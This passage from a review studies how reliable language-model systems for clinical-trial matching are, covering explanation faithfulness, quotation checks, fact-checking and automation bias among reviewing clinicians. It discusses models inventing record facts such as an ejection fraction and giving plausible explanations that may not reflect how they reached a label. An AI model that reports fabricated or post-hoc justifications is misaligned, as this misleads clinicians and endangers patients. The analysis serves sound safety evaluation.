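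Callies and colleagues found much smaller differences between types of criteria. Accuracy was 86% for both earlier treatments and other illnesses, 87% for laboratory values and 89% for demographic criteria. But they grouped criteria by subject, and one subject can include both easy and hard questions. "Has the patient ever had a heart attack?" and "Has the patient had a heart attack in the past six months?" both concern medical history, but only the second requires a date. A hospital that wants to predict where its system will fail should probably sort criteria by what the model has to do, such as comparing dates, counting conditions or judging severity.

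### What the studies scored

These studies measured misclassification but not how often explanations contained unsupported statements, so the rate of confabulation on long records remains unknown.

| Study | What the researchers scored | What happened to the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Beattie and colleagues | Labels | Researchers read them for wrong labels only |
| Callies and colleagues | Labels | Site users saw them but did not rate them |
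| TRIAGE | Labels and whole-trial verdicts | No scores reported |
| Hung and colleagues | Recommended trials | No scores reported |
| Adapted TrialGPT | Whole-trial verdicts | No scores reported |
| RECTIFIER | Yes-or-no answers | The system wrote none |

Reviewers found a confabulation rate of 0.95% with TrialMatchAI on short notes. The rate could well be higher on long records, because searches miss passages and more facts are absent. It could also be lower with newer models, as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 suggests. Checking long records would take far more work, since a reviewer who suspects an invented ejection fraction may have to look through 120 notes to be sure that it isn't there.

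## Can an explanation or a quotation reveal a wrong decision?

A coordinator can't read 120 notes for every criterion, so in practice she will read the system's explanation and perhaps look up the passage it quotes. This will catch a wrong label only if the explanation looks wrong or the quotation doesn't hold up, and wrong labels often come with plausible explanations and quotations that do hold up.

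### Readable, supported and faithful

People tend to run together three properties of a good explanation. An explanation is readable if it is clear and sounds like something a clinician would write. It is supported if the patient's record bears out its claims. It is faithful if it gives the real reason for the label, meaning the information and reasoning that led the model to its answer. Here are three explanations that a system might write for Mrs. Lind, who has had trastuzumab but no heart scan:

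| Explanation | Readable? | Supported? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Met. Her latest echocardiogram showed an ejection fraction of 60%, comfortably above the required 50%." | Yes | No | Possibly |
| "Met. She completed eight cycles of trastuzumab." | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| "Incl. 2 pos., Herceptin x8 per onc note" | Barely | Yes | Unknown |

The first explanation is the most polished and the only false one. It could still be faithful if the model answered "met" because it had produced the number 60%. The second is true, but the model may have answered "met" because most patients considered for this kind of trial have had trastuzumab. In that case, it would give the same answer for a patient who had never had the drug, and no one could tell this from the explanation it gave for Mrs. Lind.

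A reviewer can quickly judge whether an explanation is readable, but must check the patient's record to see whether it supports the explanation. Testing whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision requires experiments on the model, which a coordinator cannot run.

### What a coherent explanation is worth

In 2024, Wornow and colleagues reported that GPT-4 gave coherent explanations for 97% of its correct decisions and 75% of its incorrect ones.

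The researchers mainly wanted to cut costs by searching the notes and passing GPT-4 only the closest passages. They tried one, three, five or ten passages, and accuracy rose with the number but soon levelled off. With the better of two small models, the system beat the previous best result on one of the two main scores and fell short of it on the other, using between a third and a half of the tokens that full reading needed. The explanations came from the setting in which GPT-4 judges one criterion at a time against all of a patient's notes, so the 97% and 75% are weak evidence about explanations written from retrieved passages.

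Two clinicians rated 486 explanations as correct, partially correct or incorrect, based on how well they matched the patient's record. The explanations came from 260 correct decisions and 226 incorrect ones. The researchers sampled 20 correct decisions and up to 20 incorrect ones for each of the 13 n2c2 criteria.

| GPT-4's decision | Explanation correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
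| Correct | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Incorrect | 67% | 8% | 25% |

"Coherent" is therefore a misleading word, because the clinicians were checking whether the explanations were supported. The 97% and 75% are each the sum of the first two columns. A coordinator who reads only the explanation has less information than these clinicians had, and would probably accept even more of the explanations for wrong decisions.

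Because the sample contained almost as many wrong decisions as right ones, the percentages have to be reweighted before they apply to everyday work. Suppose a system labels 1,000 criteria, 900 of them correctly, and its explanations behave like GPT-4's:

| | Label right | Label wrong | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation at least partially correct | 873 | 75 | 7.9% |
| Explanation incorrect | 27 | 25 | 48% |
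| All labels | 900 | 100 | 10% |

Before reading the explanation, the reviewer should expect a 10% chance that the label is wrong. If she checks the explanation and finds it sound, that chance falls only to 7.9%. A bad explanation is much more informative, since nearly half of the labels with one are wrong, but only 25 of the 100 wrong labels have one. If she accepts only fully correct explanations, she catches 33 errors instead of 25 but has to recheck 132 labels instead of 52.

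A bad explanation also becomes a weaker sign of a wrong label as models improve. If the system were right 98% of the time and the other percentages stayed the same, only about one in seven bad explanations would come with a wrong label.

Wornow and colleagues suggest that when clinicians agree with the explanation for a "wrong" decision, the decision may have been right and the reference label wrong, or the criterion may allow more than one answer. This is credible, since the two n2c2 annotators agreed only moderately with each other, but it probably doesn't account for the whole 75%. When Ferber and colleagues re-examined GPT-4o's apparent errors on other data, they found 39.3% of the criteria to be ambiguous or wrongly annotated. If the same share of GPT-4's errors here were really correct decisions, with explanations as good as those for its other correct decisions, clinicians would still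 have at least partly accepted the explanations for about 61% of the remaining errors.

Some of the faults the clinicians noted most often are also hard to see in the explanation. GPT-4 reported outdated medicines and laboratory values when several notes mentioned them, and it gave too much or too little weight to signs of heart disease. A reader cannot tell an old blood sugar value from a current one unless the explanation gives its date.

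### Did the explanation produce the label?

A faithful explanation would be more useful to a reviewer, because a bad reason would point to an unreliable label. One experiment by Wornow and colleagues bears on faithfulness, though they didn't set out to test it. They removed the request for an explanation from the prompt and scored the labels again. GPT-3.5 did slightly better without the request in most settings. GPT-4's main accuracy score changed by no more than 0.02 in any of four settings, and most of the changes were decreases.

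GPT-4 could evidently reach labels of about the same quality without writing out its reasons. This makes it less likely that the written reasons strongly influenced the labels, but doesn't rule it out. The model may go through similar steps internally whether or not it writes them down. Average quality can also stay the same while some labels improve and others get worse.

A more direct test is to change the record. If the system labels the trastuzumab criterion "met" for Mrs. Lind and cites a particular note as the reason, an engineer can delete that note and run the system again. If the record no longer mentions the drug and the label is still "met", the note was not the reason. Replacing the drug's name with another drug's name is a similar test. A hospital could run a few hundred such tests automatically when it buys or updates a system, without needing clinicians to label anything.

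Another option is to leave the final decision to a logic program, as VERDICT does. The program's trace then shows the actual steps from the facts to the verdict. But language models still extract the facts, and the trace can't show why a model misread a sentence.

### Requiring a quotation

Software can check a quotation without interpreting it. If the model has to copy the sentence that supports its label, a program can search the source text for that exact sentence.

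*Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this requirement on eligibility text, although not on patients. The researchers gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 randomised cancer trials and asked whether each trial accepted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease, both or neither. The models could also answer "unclear". In one condition they gave only a label, and in the other they also had to quote the abstract word for word. The researchers ran every abstract three times in each condition. A program checked each quotation against the abstract, requiring an exact match except for spacing.

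| Model | Accuracy, label only | Accuracy, label and quotation | Quotations not found in the abstract | Genuine quotations with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.5% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 91.0% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 72.5% | 3.5% | 22% |

The last two columns follow from the rates that the researchers published. All three models have since had successors.

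Asking for a quotation did not make the labels more accurate, and only Claude's drop in accuracy was statistically significant. All three models answered "unclear" about two percentage points more often when they had to quote, which may be a benefit if they were withholding answers they couldn't support. "Unclear" answers seem to count as errors in the accuracy figures, and they explain much of GPT-5.2's low score.

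The quotations were nearly always real. Of those the models gave, between 1% and 4% failed the check. The paper reports valid quotations in 83% to 91% of runs, but most of the other runs contained no quotation, usually because the model had answered "unclear".

The last column matters more for finding wrong decisions. More than a fifth of Claude's genuine quotations accompanied a wrong label. Discarding every answer with an invalid quotation barely changed the models' F1 scores (from 0.916 to 0.917 for GPT-5.2, and from 0.777 to 0.774 for Claude). The check found invented text, which was seldom the reason for a wrong label.

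Some of these errors occur because the abstracts are incomplete. The reference labels were based partly on the full articles, and an abstract may mention only metastatic patients when the trial also accepted localised disease. A model that answers "metastatic" and quotes the abstract correctly is then wrong because the abstract omitted localised disease. The same kind of error occurs in a hospital when the search step leaves out the note that determines eligibility.

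There is also some reason to doubt that the quotations were faithful. The required format put the label before the quotation, so the model had already answered when it wrote the quotation. Gemini's quotations varied considerably between runs, even though its labels were fairly stable. This variation alone doesn't prove that the quotations were unfaithful, because an abstract can contain two equally good sentences, but it is what one would expect if the model chose a label and then looked for a sentence to match.

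### What string matching catches and misses

A program that compares strings of characters can establish only that the quoted words occur in the source. These invented examples add some details to Mrs. Lind's record:

| Quotation in the explanation | What the record contains | Result of the check | Should the reviewer worry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "LVEF 60%" | No ejection fraction anywhere | Fails | Yes, the value is invented |
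| "evidence of brain metastases" | "no evidence of brain metastases" | Passes | Yes, the quotation leaves out the "no" |
| "ejection fraction is 62%" | That sentence in a letter from 2021, and "EF 45" last month | Passes | Yes, the value is outdated |
| "trastuzumab can weaken the heart" | That sentence in a leaflet for patients | Passes | Yes, it says nothing about her heart |
| "Trastuzumab, 8 cycles" | The drug and the number in separate columns of a table | Fails | No, only the layout differs |

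The first row shows a real strength. An invented test result is among the most dangerous things an explanation can contain, and if the model presents it as a quotation, a simple program can catch it in a fraction of a second. A system could then send the criterion to a person. But the check passes if the model writes "her heart function is normal" in its own words and quotes the sentence about trastuzumab.

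False alarms like the one in the last row can be very common. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of whether language models follow professional codes of ethics, uses a model as a judge and requires it to quote the offending words for each violation. A strict search found only 62.3% of 1,343 quotations. In 288 of the 506 failures, the judge had left out formatting symbols, and in another 133 it had shortened or reordered the quotation. The remaining 85 quotations, or 6.3% of the total, were truly absent. Hospital records full of tables and scanned pages would probably cause similar false alarms, and staff who see five of them for every real one will soon ignore the warning.

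A search for a quotation in its source text should ignore differences in formatting and spacing, but not differences that could change the meaning. If the search allowed a missing word or a changed digit, it would accept "brain metastases" as a match for "no brain metastases" and "EF 54" as a match for "EF 45".

Quotations also don't help when a record contains nothing about a criterion, because there is nothing to quote. Windisch and colleagues therefore didn't ask for a quotation with an answer of "unclear". In the TrialGPT review, GPT-4's cited sentences mostly matched the physicians' choices, but 60% of pairs had no relevant sentence, so a quotation check would have had nothing to confirm in those pairs.

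#### Asking a second model

A program can't tell whether a quotation is relevant, but another language model might. Windisch and colleagues gave each label and quotation to a judge model and asked whether the quotation supported the label. Each of the three models judged its own answers and those of the other two. Depending on the pairing, the judges accepted between 48% and 79% of the answers that came with a quotation.

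This filter did find wrong labels. Claude's F1 score rose from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917 on the answers that the judges accepted. But the judges also rejected many correct labels. They turned down 41% to 52% of Gemini's answers, although fewer than one in ten were wrong. A hospital that used such a filter would have to recheck about half of its best model's output by hand. No clinician checked the judges' verdicts, so the judges may have wrongly rejected some good quotations.

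The judge saw only the label and the quotation, so it could detect that a sentence was irrelevant but not that it was outdated or cut short. Any sensible judge would accept "ejection fraction is 62%" as support for the label "met". To find the error, the judge would need the date of the letter and the later result. Windisch and colleagues suggest that models could return the position of the quotation in the source text. Software could then show the whole sentence and the document's date and type, which would help both the judge and a human reviewer spot a missing "no" or an old letter.

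### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Atomic fact-checking goes further than a quotation by splitting an answer into the smallest statements that can be checked separately and checking each one against trusted documents. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for questions about cancer treatment. A language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) writes an answer from medical guidelines and splits it into about seven statements. For each statement, the system searches the guidelines again and the model decides whether the statement is true. It rewrites the false ones, checks them again up to three times, and then rewrites the whole answer.

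The check rarely flagged correct statements, but it missed more than half of the false ones. According to medical experts, it found 47% of the false statements in a test of 60 questions and 46% in 40 real cases from a tumour board. After the corrections, half of the tumour board answers were better and 7.5% were worse. The whole process used about ten times as many tokens as just writing the answer.

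Some of the same researchers tested the effect in a randomised trial of 356 clinicians, *Atomic fact-checking increases clinician trust* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026). Trust rose from 27% to 67% when the treatment recommendations came as separate claims with links to the source guidelines.

That is a large effect, but it shows only that clinicians trusted more recommendations, not that they trusted the right ones. Suppose clinicians see 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and trust 67. Those 67 could all be right, or they could include all ten wrong ones, and the trust rate would be 67% either way. The second outcome is a real possibility because a false claim that the checker misses looks as well documented as a true one.

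To measure correct trust, researchers have to count what happens to right and wrong advice separately. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians who answered questions about skin diseases. Each physician first answered alone, then saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their mind. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The cases in which advice could help or harm look like this:

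| | Physician thought a source supported the advice | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, physician wrong at first: took the advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Advice wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were more willing to accept advice when its sources seemed to support it, whether the advice was right or wrong. They gained overall because the advice was usually right. The lower row rests on only 48 decisions, and the supportive sources were not randomly assigned. Physicians already convinced by an answer may have judged its sources more favorably, so the sources may not explain all of the difference in acceptance.

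Beginners benefited less and were harmed to a similar degree. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students and found that misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

The method should carry over to trial matching better than the trust figures. Splitting "Met. She had eight cycles of trastuzumab, and her ejection fraction stayed at 60%" into two claims would make the second much easier to question. The trust figures carry over less well because an oncologist can check treatment advice against what she knows about the disease, but a coordinator can't work out Mrs. Lind's ejection fraction from expertise.

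Guidelines are also edited to be consistent, while a patient's record may contradict itself. The system of Vladika and colleagues accepts the facts about the patient from the question it receives, but trial matching has to check those facts against the record. Checking claims one at a time also does not test whether the label follows from them. For Mrs. Lind, a system could correctly confirm that "There is no ejection fraction in the record", link this claim to the unanswered scan request, and still print "not met" beside it.

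## Do clinicians catch the errors when they review the output?

A coordinator or doctor normally reviews a matching system's output before anyone approaches a patient. Fang and colleagues count this review among the safeguards of TrialGPT 2.0, because clinicians stay responsible for every recommendation and referral. Trials suggest that reviewers correct many of the wrong labels they see. Reviewers also seem to make some errors because they follow the system, but the trial-matching studies did not measure how often this happens.

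### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People may overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation.

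A coordinator reviewing the output can make two kinds of mistake. She may accept a false statement, such as an invented ejection fraction of 60% for Mrs. Lind. She may also miss a problem because the system did not flag it, such as new headaches mentioned in last week's note, which should prompt another brain scan.

*Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease care, argues that automation bias makes confabulations easy to overlook. It cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted the computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

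*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that the bias also grows as output becomes harder to check. It may therefore be stronger in trial matching when the records are long.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access could have scored much higher by following its answers.

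### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to plant errors. Researchers take past records whose labels experts have already settled, introduce errors into some of the system's output, and ask coordinators to review it as usual. They then count how many planted errors the coordinators correct.

Some pairs are hard for anyone, so a comparison group has to judge the same records without AI. Suppose researchers plant 50 wrong labels, and coordinators who see these labels correct 30, while coordinators without AI get 42 of the same 50 pairs right.

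| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | 30 / 50 | 60% |
| Accuracy without AI | 42 / 50 | 84% |
| Net harm from the wrong labels | (42 − 30) / 50 | 24 percentage points |

The coordinators left 20 of the 50 planted errors in place, but about eight of those pairs would probably have been wrong anyway. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the correction rate is about 46% to 74%.

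The test should also include correct labels, because a reviewer who rejects every label would catch every planted error but also wrongly reject the correct ones. Some correct labels should come with invented findings.

No one seems to have tested this for trial matching yet, but researchers have run similar tests in diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

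Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions.

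The physicians with flawed suggestions chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those was about 62%, so most physicians still got them right. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from the lack of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice.

The figures are much lower in pathology, where doctors examine the tissue themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. Twelve observations, or one for every ten wrong predictions, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases, and its pathologists were reluctant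 to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first impression, whether or not the suggestion was correct. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

A coordinator's situation is probably between the radiologists' and the pathologists'. She can look up the evidence, but it is not in front of her, and after months of using a system that is usually right, she has good reason to trust it.

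### Prescreening with and without AI

In a randomised study published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Parikh, Kolla and colleagues compared coordinators with and without AI, using past records of patients with lung or colorectal cancer. DecenTrialz's *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence*, a copy of the study's registration, lists 355 patients and dates from August 2023 to July 2024, so the software is now old. The coordinators extracted the facts on which eligibility depends, such as cancer stage, but did not decide whether patients were eligible.

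The main outcome was chart-level accuracy. For each patient's chart, this is the share of items on which the coordinator exactly matched the reference standard, and the researchers averaged it over all charts. According to the copy of the registration on Syfrah, two or three clinicians set the reference standard without knowing which group a chart belonged to. Parikh, in *Ravi B. Parikh: How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, gives these results:

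| | Coordinators alone | Coordinators with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chart-level accuracy | 71% | 76% |
| Accuracy on biomarkers | 81% | 91% |
| Accuracy on ECOG status | Higher | Lower |
| Time per chart | About 37 minutes | About 37 minutes |

The conference report of the same study gave figures of 71.5% and 76.1%, based on 356 charts and two coordinators, according to Massive Bio's *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*. With so few coordinators, the study provides little evidence of how much people differ in their response to AI.

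AI assistance removed about one in six errors overall and about half of those on biomarkers. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the AI alone was less accurate than the coordinators alone, but does not give the figure. The coordinators' accuracy rose by five points with AI assistance, which is good evidence that they reviewed the output, since copying it would have lowered their accuracy to the AI's level.

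*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health care studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

Coordinators rated patients' ECOG status less accurately with AI than without it, which is the best evidence of automation bias in prescreening. ECOG status rates how well a patient copes with daily life, and many cancer trials require a good rating. Parikh reports that staff did worse in areas where the AI was badly wrong, and that in other areas they distrusted correct answers and did worse than the AI alone. These results are averages for whole categories, so they don't show how many individual errors the coordinators corrected.

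Parikh attributes the unchanged review time to staff spending less time looking for information and more time checking the AI's work, which may have kept them from relying on the AI too much. By contrast, Guido and colleagues, also cited by Qian, found in another randomised comparison of oncology prescreening that human-AI teams were substantially faster but no more accurate. A hospital may have to balance saving time against improving accuracy.

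Mendel.ai funded Parikh's study but, according to Winship Cancer Institute, had no role in its design or analysis. Parikh's conference disclosures, in ASCO's *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening*, list an ownership interest in Mendel.

### The randomised trial of RECTIFIER

After testing RECTIFIER's accuracy on past records, Mass General Brigham used the system to recruit for a heart failure trial. The researchers first filtered patients by database fields, such as age and diagnosis, and randomly assigned the remaining 4,476 to manual or AI-assisted screening. Staff had the same number of hours each week for both groups. *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* explains that in the AI group, RECTIFIER screened the notes and staff then quickly reviewed the charts of patients it marked as eligible.

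| | Manual screening | AI-assisted screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,234 | 2,242 |
| Found eligible | 284 (12.7%) | 458 (20.4%) |
| Enrolled | 19 (0.9%) | 35 (1.6%) |

HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives hazard ratios of 1.78 for eligibility and 1.79 for enrolment, so patients in the AI group reached both outcomes at nearly 1.8 times the comparison group's rate.

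The trial did not measure how many of RECTIFIER's false matches the staff caught. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials* (Blood, 2025) lists the trial's outcomes as eligibility determination, enrolment, a score that combined enrolment with eligibility, and whether eligibility rates were fair across groups of patients.

Blood's slides suggest that the AI group produced more eligible patients because screening was faster. Eligibility rates hardly differed, at 21.7% for women and 21.6% for men under manual screening, and 20.7% and 21.4% with AI. Since only 12.7% of the whole manual group was found eligible, these rates must refer to the patients staff had screened. Staff therefore screened roughly 1,300 of the 2,234 patients by hand, but nearly all of the 2,242 with AI.

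The enrolment figures also provide no evidence that the AI's list was full of unsuitable patients. Of those found eligible, 7.6% enrolled in the AI group and 6.7% in the manual group, and the staff who phoned them did not know how they had been screened. But only 54 people enrolled, and whether someone joins depends on much besides eligibility. Kern (2026) cites a randomised trial of 20,707 patients in which a model performed well but enrolment did not change.

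Staff reviewed only the patients whom RECTIFIER accepted, so they could not correct false rejections. In the earlier accuracy study, the system missed about 8% of eligible patients. At that rate, it would have missed about 40 here. The faster screening more than offset this loss.

Three of the investigators, including Blood, report owning equity in a company called AIwithCare.

### TrialGPT 2.0

Fang and colleagues' evaluation of TrialGPT 2.0, from September 2026, is the most detailed of the three. The system now assesses all of a trial's criteria together, instead of giving each one a separate label, and gives the patient-trial pair a fit score from 0 to 100. Scores above 90 count as "Highly Recommended", 80 to 90 as "Possible Match" and anything lower as "Low Fit". The reviewer also sees the reasons for and against, the missing information and a short rationale. The main tests used GPT-4.1,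 an old model by the end of 2026.

#### 900 pairs with and without assistance

At the National Cancer Institute, clinicians judged 100 patients against the same nine cancer trials, for a total of 900 patient-trial pairs. One clinician first labelled every pair without seeing TrialGPT 2.0's output. Two others then labelled every pair, each using TrialGPT 2.0 for a different half of the patients, so each pair had three human labels, one of them assisted. If all three agreed, their label became the consensus. Otherwise, a fourth clinician decided.

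Some of the counts below follow from the published figures:

| | System alone | Clinicians with it | Clinicians without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the consensus | 89.0% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Wrong labels | 99 | 54 | 52 |
| "Low Fit" pairs labelled "Highly Recommended" | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| "Highly Recommended" pairs labelled "Low Fit" | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Other wrong labels | 88 | 49 | 36 |

Always answering "Low Fit" would have given 80% agreement, because 723 of the 900 pairs were in that category. TrialGPT 2.0 correctly classified 87.3% of the "Highly Recommended" pairs and 92.8% of the "Low Fit" pairs, but only 27 of the 59 pairs in between (45.8%).

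Assistance changed the kinds of errors but did not reduce their total number. The worst false matches fell from 14 to one, while errors involving the middle category rose from 36 to 49. The worst false rejections rose from two to four, but these counts are too small to support a conclusion. For a hospital that mainly wants to avoid approaching unsuitable patients, the drop in false matches outweighs the extra middle-category errors.

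The clinicians' own labels helped form the consensus, as in the review of the first TrialGPT. This favours the clinicians over the system and may explain part of TrialGPT 2.0's five-point deficit. The consensus is fairer for comparing assisted with unassisted clinicians, since each group contributed one label per pair.

The same figures give a lower limit on how many errors the reviewers corrected. The system mislabelled 99 pairs, and the assisted clinicians mislabelled 54. Even if the system had also mislabelled all 54 of those pairs, the clinicians corrected its other 45 errors, or 45% of the total. They also withheld the "Highly Recommended" label from at least seven of the system's eight worst false matches. The true correction rate could be much higher, because the system had probably labelled some of the 54 pairs correctly.

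#### How much time did the clinicians save?

Assistance cut the average decision time from 129.8 to 58.4 seconds per patient, a reduction of 55%. These times cover nine trials, so the clinicians spent about 6.5 seconds on each trial instead of 14.4.

The measured time excludes reading the patient's notes. If reading them took two minutes in both conditions, the saving would be 29% of the total time. The notes averaged 325 words, and the clinicians judged the same nine trials for every patient, so they soon knew what to look for. In Parikh's study, where staff worked through whole charts, the time did not fall.

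In six and a half seconds, a reviewer can compare a recommendation with a case they have just read but cannot check each statement in the explanation. Some reviewers may therefore have relied on their own impression of the case and used the explanation mainly as a reminder.

#### What reviewers of a short list can't see

In four other settings, clinicians reviewed up to ten of the trials that the system rated "Highly Recommended" for each patient. They labelled 440 patient-trial pairs from 188 patients. For 91% of the patients, the list included at least one trial that the clinicians would recommend. They considered the patient eligible for 87% of the listed trials and recommended 83%.

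Reviewers of a list of suggested trials can remove a bad suggestion but can't notice a good trial that is missing. Fang and colleagues measured how often the right trial was missing, using 126 invented patients, each written by NIH investigators to fit a particular trial. TrialGPT 2.0 placed the intended trial in its top ten for 70% of patients, averaged over the contributing institutes, so a reviewer of the top ten would not have seen it for the other 30%. The figure was 54% for the first TrialGPT, 43% for ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Thinking and 21% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two chatbots had a harder task because they had to search the NIH's trial registry on the web.

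On the older public test sets, the system was 3.2 times as fast as the first TrialGPT, and its precision among the first ten results was 4.5% higher.

#### The tumour board

From February to July 2026, a tumour board at the University of Illinois used TrialGPT 2.0 for 27 patients. A tumour board is a group of specialists who discuss difficult cancer cases together. The board's staff searched for trials in their usual way while the system produced its own list. The clinicians then reviewed both lists and chose which trials to recommend.

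| The system's 339 suggestions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 45 | 13.3% |
| Eligible but not recommended | 282 | 83.2% |
| Ineligible | 12 | 3.5% |

The board recommended 54 trials. Of these, 37 came only from TrialGPT 2.0, nine only from the staff's search, and eight from both. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21.

The clinicians turned down 294 of the system's suggestions, so they were not accepting whatever it offered. In most of these cases, the patient could have joined the trial but it made little clinical sense, for instance because a standard treatment was better or the patient was too frail for intensive treatment. Specialists can make this kind of judgement from their own knowledge.

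The 12 ineligible trials are the false matches the board caught. Any it missed would be among the other 327, and the researchers could not identify them because the board's opinion was the only standard. Fang and colleagues did not follow the patients to formal screening, which would have exposed at least some mistakes.

In three cases, all the recommended trials came from the staff's search. TrialGPT 2.0 had read the criteria too literally:

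- It ruled a patient out of a trial for untreated lung cancer because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. Doctors had given that chemotherapy when they mistook the lung tumours for the spread of another cancer, so the lung cancer itself was effectively untreated.
- It rejected a trial that suited the tumour's biomarker because the protocol allowed no other treatment after a certain drug, and the patient had received one.
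- It ranked suitable trials low because the patient was in poor general health and had serious illnesses, including advanced dementia.

The first is plainly an error, since the system used a fact from the record without accounting for why the treatment was given. The other two are less clear. If a protocol forbids treatment in between and the patient has had some, she is ineligible on a strict reading, even though the board thought the trial worth discussing.

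The clinicians found these trials because the staff had also searched independently, not because they reviewed the system's output. A hospital that drops its own search to save money would lose this protection.

#### Did anyone count unsupported explanations?

Fang and colleagues did not count the errors that clinicians caught. They sorted clinicians' comments on rejected recommendations into categories such as biomarker mismatch and limited benefit, but had no category for statements that the patient's record did not support. Thirteen reviewers also completed a questionnaire, in which "content safety" had the highest average score, 4.92 out of 5. That item asked whether they had seen violent, offensive or otherwise harmful content, which would not ordinarily include an invented ejection fraction.

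Another experiment in the paper could have shown how often the system makes up a missing fact. For 100 patient-trial pairs, the researchers removed a fact the trial depended on, such as a biomarker result, and ran the system again. Its confidence score fell much more than when they removed an irrelevant fact, as it should. The explanations from those runs would show whether the system listed the fact as missing or made one up, but the paper reports only the scores.

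### Does review work, or do reviewers follow the system?

These studies can be read as showing that review works. In Parikh's study, coordinators using the AI did better than both the AI alone and colleagues working without it. At the National Cancer Institute, clinicians using the system corrected at least 45 of its 99 errors, and agreement with the consensus was as high with the system as without it.

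The other reading is that reviewers follow the system when it is wrong, and that the averages hide this. An invented breakdown of the 900 pairs shows how that could happen:

| | Right with assistance | Right without assistance |
|---|---|---|
| 801 pairs the system got right | 793 (99%) | 769 (96%) |
| 99 pairs the system got wrong | 53 (54%) | 79 (80%) |
| All 900 pairs | 846 (94.0%) | 848 (94.2%) |

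This version keeps the published totals, but in it assistance makes clinicians much worse on the pairs where they need to catch an error. The same totals are equally consistent with assistance doing no harm. Fang and colleagues could settle which is true by publishing the results for the 99 pairs separately, since they have an assisted label, an unassisted label and the system's own label for every pair. That would work much like a test with planted errors, although it would still miss any error that the clinicians and the system shared.

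Both readings are probably right, for different kinds of error. Reviewers are good at catching mistakes they can recognise from what they already know, such as a trial for the wrong cancer or a treatment that the patient is too ill to tolerate. They are more likely to accept the system's output when checking it would take a long search. Mrs. Lind's oncologist has just read her clear brain scan, so she would immediately question a statement that Mrs. Lind has brain metastases. An invented ejection fraction of 60% would not surprise her, so she would have little reason to check it.

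Review will probably help less as models improve. In Parikh's study, the AI was weaker than the coordinators, so their corrections mattered a great deal. In diagnosis, language models are already stronger than doctors, and *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials in which doctors with a model did not reliably outperform the model alone. If a matching system is right 98% of the time and reviewers wrongly change 3% of its correct labels, they introduce more errors than they could remove. Reviewers would then do more good by concentrating on the few cases most likely to be wrong.

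## Which cases can the system itself send to a person?

With automatic referral, the matching system picks out the cases most likely to be wrong so that reviewers can concentrate on them. It sends a whole case, or a single criterion, to a person instead of deciding it. The system decides the remaining cases alone, so no reviewer sees the errors among them.

### Coverage and unseen errors

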